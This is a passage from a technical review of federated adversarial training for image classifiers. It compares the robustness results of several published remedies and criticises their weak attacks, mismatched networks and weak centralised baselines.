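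A server with 10,000 labelled images could also train a model on those alone. Dang and colleagues don't report that baseline, so it's unclear how much the clients' own data adds. The baseline would matter most in their runs with ten clients, where each client had 4,000 images of its own and 5,000 shared ones.

A larger problem with the robustness figures is that the table relies on FGSM, the weakest of the usual attacks, and that Dang and colleagues add random noise to the attacked images before classifying them. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the attack limit of 0.031, and partly destroys the attacker's change. An attacker who knew about the noise could average the gradient over many random draws and find a change that survives, but the paper's attacks don't do this. Its introduction lists randomisation among the defences that stronger attacks have beaten.

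Some of the results also can't be valid measures of robustness. The centralised model scored 78.65% on natural images but 81% under CW and 83% under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. With five IID clients, accuracy under seven-step PGD was 71%, higher than the 63.07% under one-step FGSM. The CW, DeepFool and PGD results are all whole numbers, which would make sense if they came from a small sample of test images.

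Dang and colleagues conclude that data sharing beats CalFAT, with 68.52% natural accuracy against 64.69%. They give their own FGSM accuracy as 50.17% in the text and 54.66% in the table, against about 35% for CalFAT. But they tested data sharing on a modified ResNet-18, while their CalFAT figures match those that Chen and colleagues obtained with a small convolutional network. On ResNet-18, CalFAT reached 76.73% natural accuracy, 8.21 points higher than data sharing, without shared images or noise.

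The data-sharing results also predate the December 2025 study. The highest natural accuracy, 85.04% with ten clients and two classes each, already appears in *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*, from 2023. That figure is 18.81 points above the result for ten IID clients without sharing. Non-IID clients shouldn't outperform IID ones by that much, so the two runs probably differ in more than the data split. One difference is that sharing nearly doubles the number of images each client trains on per epoch.

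### Robustness to transferred attacks

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, August 2026) reports a defence that can approach centralised robustness. The attacker in this study is a client who builds adversarial examples on its own local model and sends them to other clients, whose models differ. An example transfers if it fools both models.

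The defence combines adversarial training with a filter on the input. The filter uses a singular value decomposition to express an image as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. It then multiplies each strength by a number that the client learns during training, aiming to weaken the patterns that attackers exploit. If an image has patterns of strength 10, 3 and 0.5, and the learned numbers are 1, 1 and 0.2, the weakest pattern drops to 0.1 and the others stay the same. Clients train on ordinary and adversarial images with equal weight, and the server combines their models with FedProx.

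The accuracies under one of the four attacks, VMI-FGSM, a version of FGSM with many steps designed to transfer well, are as follows (in per cent):

| Dataset and network | Centralised | FAT, IID | Defence, IID | FAT, non-IID | Defence, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | 83.79 | 80.57 | 83.93 | 47.47 | 56.73 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 94.57 | 81.57 | 83.26 | 47.52 | 52.58 |
| SVHN, WRN28 | 87.57 | 54.90 | 56.48 | 23.47 | 25.20 |
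| SVHN, VGG11 | 90.20 | 43.13 | 48.71 | 27.64 | 28.95 |

On IID data, the claim is true only in the first row, where the defended federated model matches the centralised one. In the other three rows, the federated model is 11 to 41 points behind. Xiong and colleagues give no centralised results alongside their non-IID ones, but a model trained on pooled data doesn't depend on how the clients' data is split, so the same centralised column is a rough guide. The defence trails it by 27 points in the best case and 62 in the worst. The comparison is rough because the attacker's model, and therefore the attack, changes with the split.

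On uneven CIFAR-10 data, the defence adds 9.26 points with WRN28 and 5.06 with VGG11, but on uneven SVHN data it adds less than two.

Transferred attacks are also an easier test than PGD on the model itself. In ordinary federated learning, a malicious client has the shared model and doesn't need to rely on transfer. Xiong and colleagues assume that clients keep their own locally trained versions, so their test is relevant to personalised federations. Their results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker with the victim's weights. The input filter would need its own test, since such an attacker could compute gradients through it.

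### Why the remedies can't be ranked

The test conditions differ too much for a league table. These are the ones behind the main CIFAR-10 results on uneven data:

| Remedy | Clients | Uneven split | Network | Strictest test | Centralised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDynAT | 5 or 10 | s = 2 | NIN, VGG-9 | PGD | Yes |
| SFAT | 5 | s = 2 | NIN | AutoAttack | Yes |
| CalFAT | 5 | Dirichlet, 0.1 | Small convolutional network | AutoAttack | No |
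| Data sharing | 5 or 10 | One or two classes per client | Modified ResNet-18 | PGD and CW, with added noise | Yes |
| Input filter | 10 or 100 | Dirichlet, 0.1 to 1 | VGG11, WRN28 | Transferred attacks | Yes, on IID data |

The same method, plain federated adversarial training, gives very different results under different experimental conditions. With CIFAR-10 split unevenly among five clients, its natural accuracy was 67.5% in Shah and colleagues' study, 57.45% in Zhu and colleagues' and 46.96% in Chen and colleagues'. This range of about 20 points is larger than the gain from any remedy in those three studies.

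The two highest figures come from the same network and the same split, but from different training schedules. Shah's centralised model reaches 75% natural accuracy and Zhu's reaches 66.47%, so Shah's plain federated model is more accurate on natural images than Zhu's centralised one. Yet the gaps in natural accuracy between centralised and federated training are fairly close, at 7.5 points for Shah and 9.02 for Zhu. Measuring each federated model against a centralised model trained in the same way removes much of the difference between studies, so the gap is a better basis for comparison than the accuracy.

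The ranking of the remedies could also depend on which accuracy test is used. CalFAT's natural accuracy of 64.69% is slightly higher than SFAT's 63.44%, but its AutoAttack accuracy of 22.91% is 9.45 points lower. Most of that gap was there before either remedy, since plain FAT scored 22.47% under AutoAttack in the CalFAT study and 29.20% in the SFAT study.

Federated algorithms give contradictory results for the same reason. SCAFFOLD raised the AutoAttack accuracy of plain FAT by 1.75 points in Zhu's test and lowered it by 2.20 points in Chen's.

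A centralised model trained once on pooled data serves as the comparison for every split and every number of clients, as long as the network and attack stay the same. Researchers who already train seven methods five times each on four datasets could add it with very little extra compute.

### How strong the centralised baselines are

A small gap between federated and centralised training can mean little if the centralised model is poor. SFAT's baseline, a centralised NIN model, scores 34.48% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores 44.04%, and by 2024 the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, had reached 73.71% at the same attack limit of 8/255. A federated NIN model that closed the whole gap would still score less than half as high as that 2024 model.

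SFAT's gain of 3.16 points under AutoAttack is also small next to the 9.56-point gap between NIN and the 2017 network. An institution with enough computing power might gain more robustness from a bigger network than from any of the remedies.

Weak baselines may also hide part of the loss. A small network has too little capacity to fit adversarial images well, whether training is centralised or federated, so both models score low and their accuracies can look similar. The AutoAttack gap on NIN is 15% of the centralised accuracy. If the same proportion held for a model at 73.71%, the gap would be about 11 points, but nobody has measured this. In the IID experiments of Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the robust gap was larger for ResNet-50 (6.98 points) than for a small network (4.57), which hints that the gap grows with network size.

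Besides very large networks, the best centralised models use many millions of synthetic training images from generative models. In the CIFAR-10 work, those generative models were trained on the pooled training set, which a federation lacks. Clients that can't pool their photographs would have to train the generator by federated learning too, or use one trained on public images that may not resemble their own.
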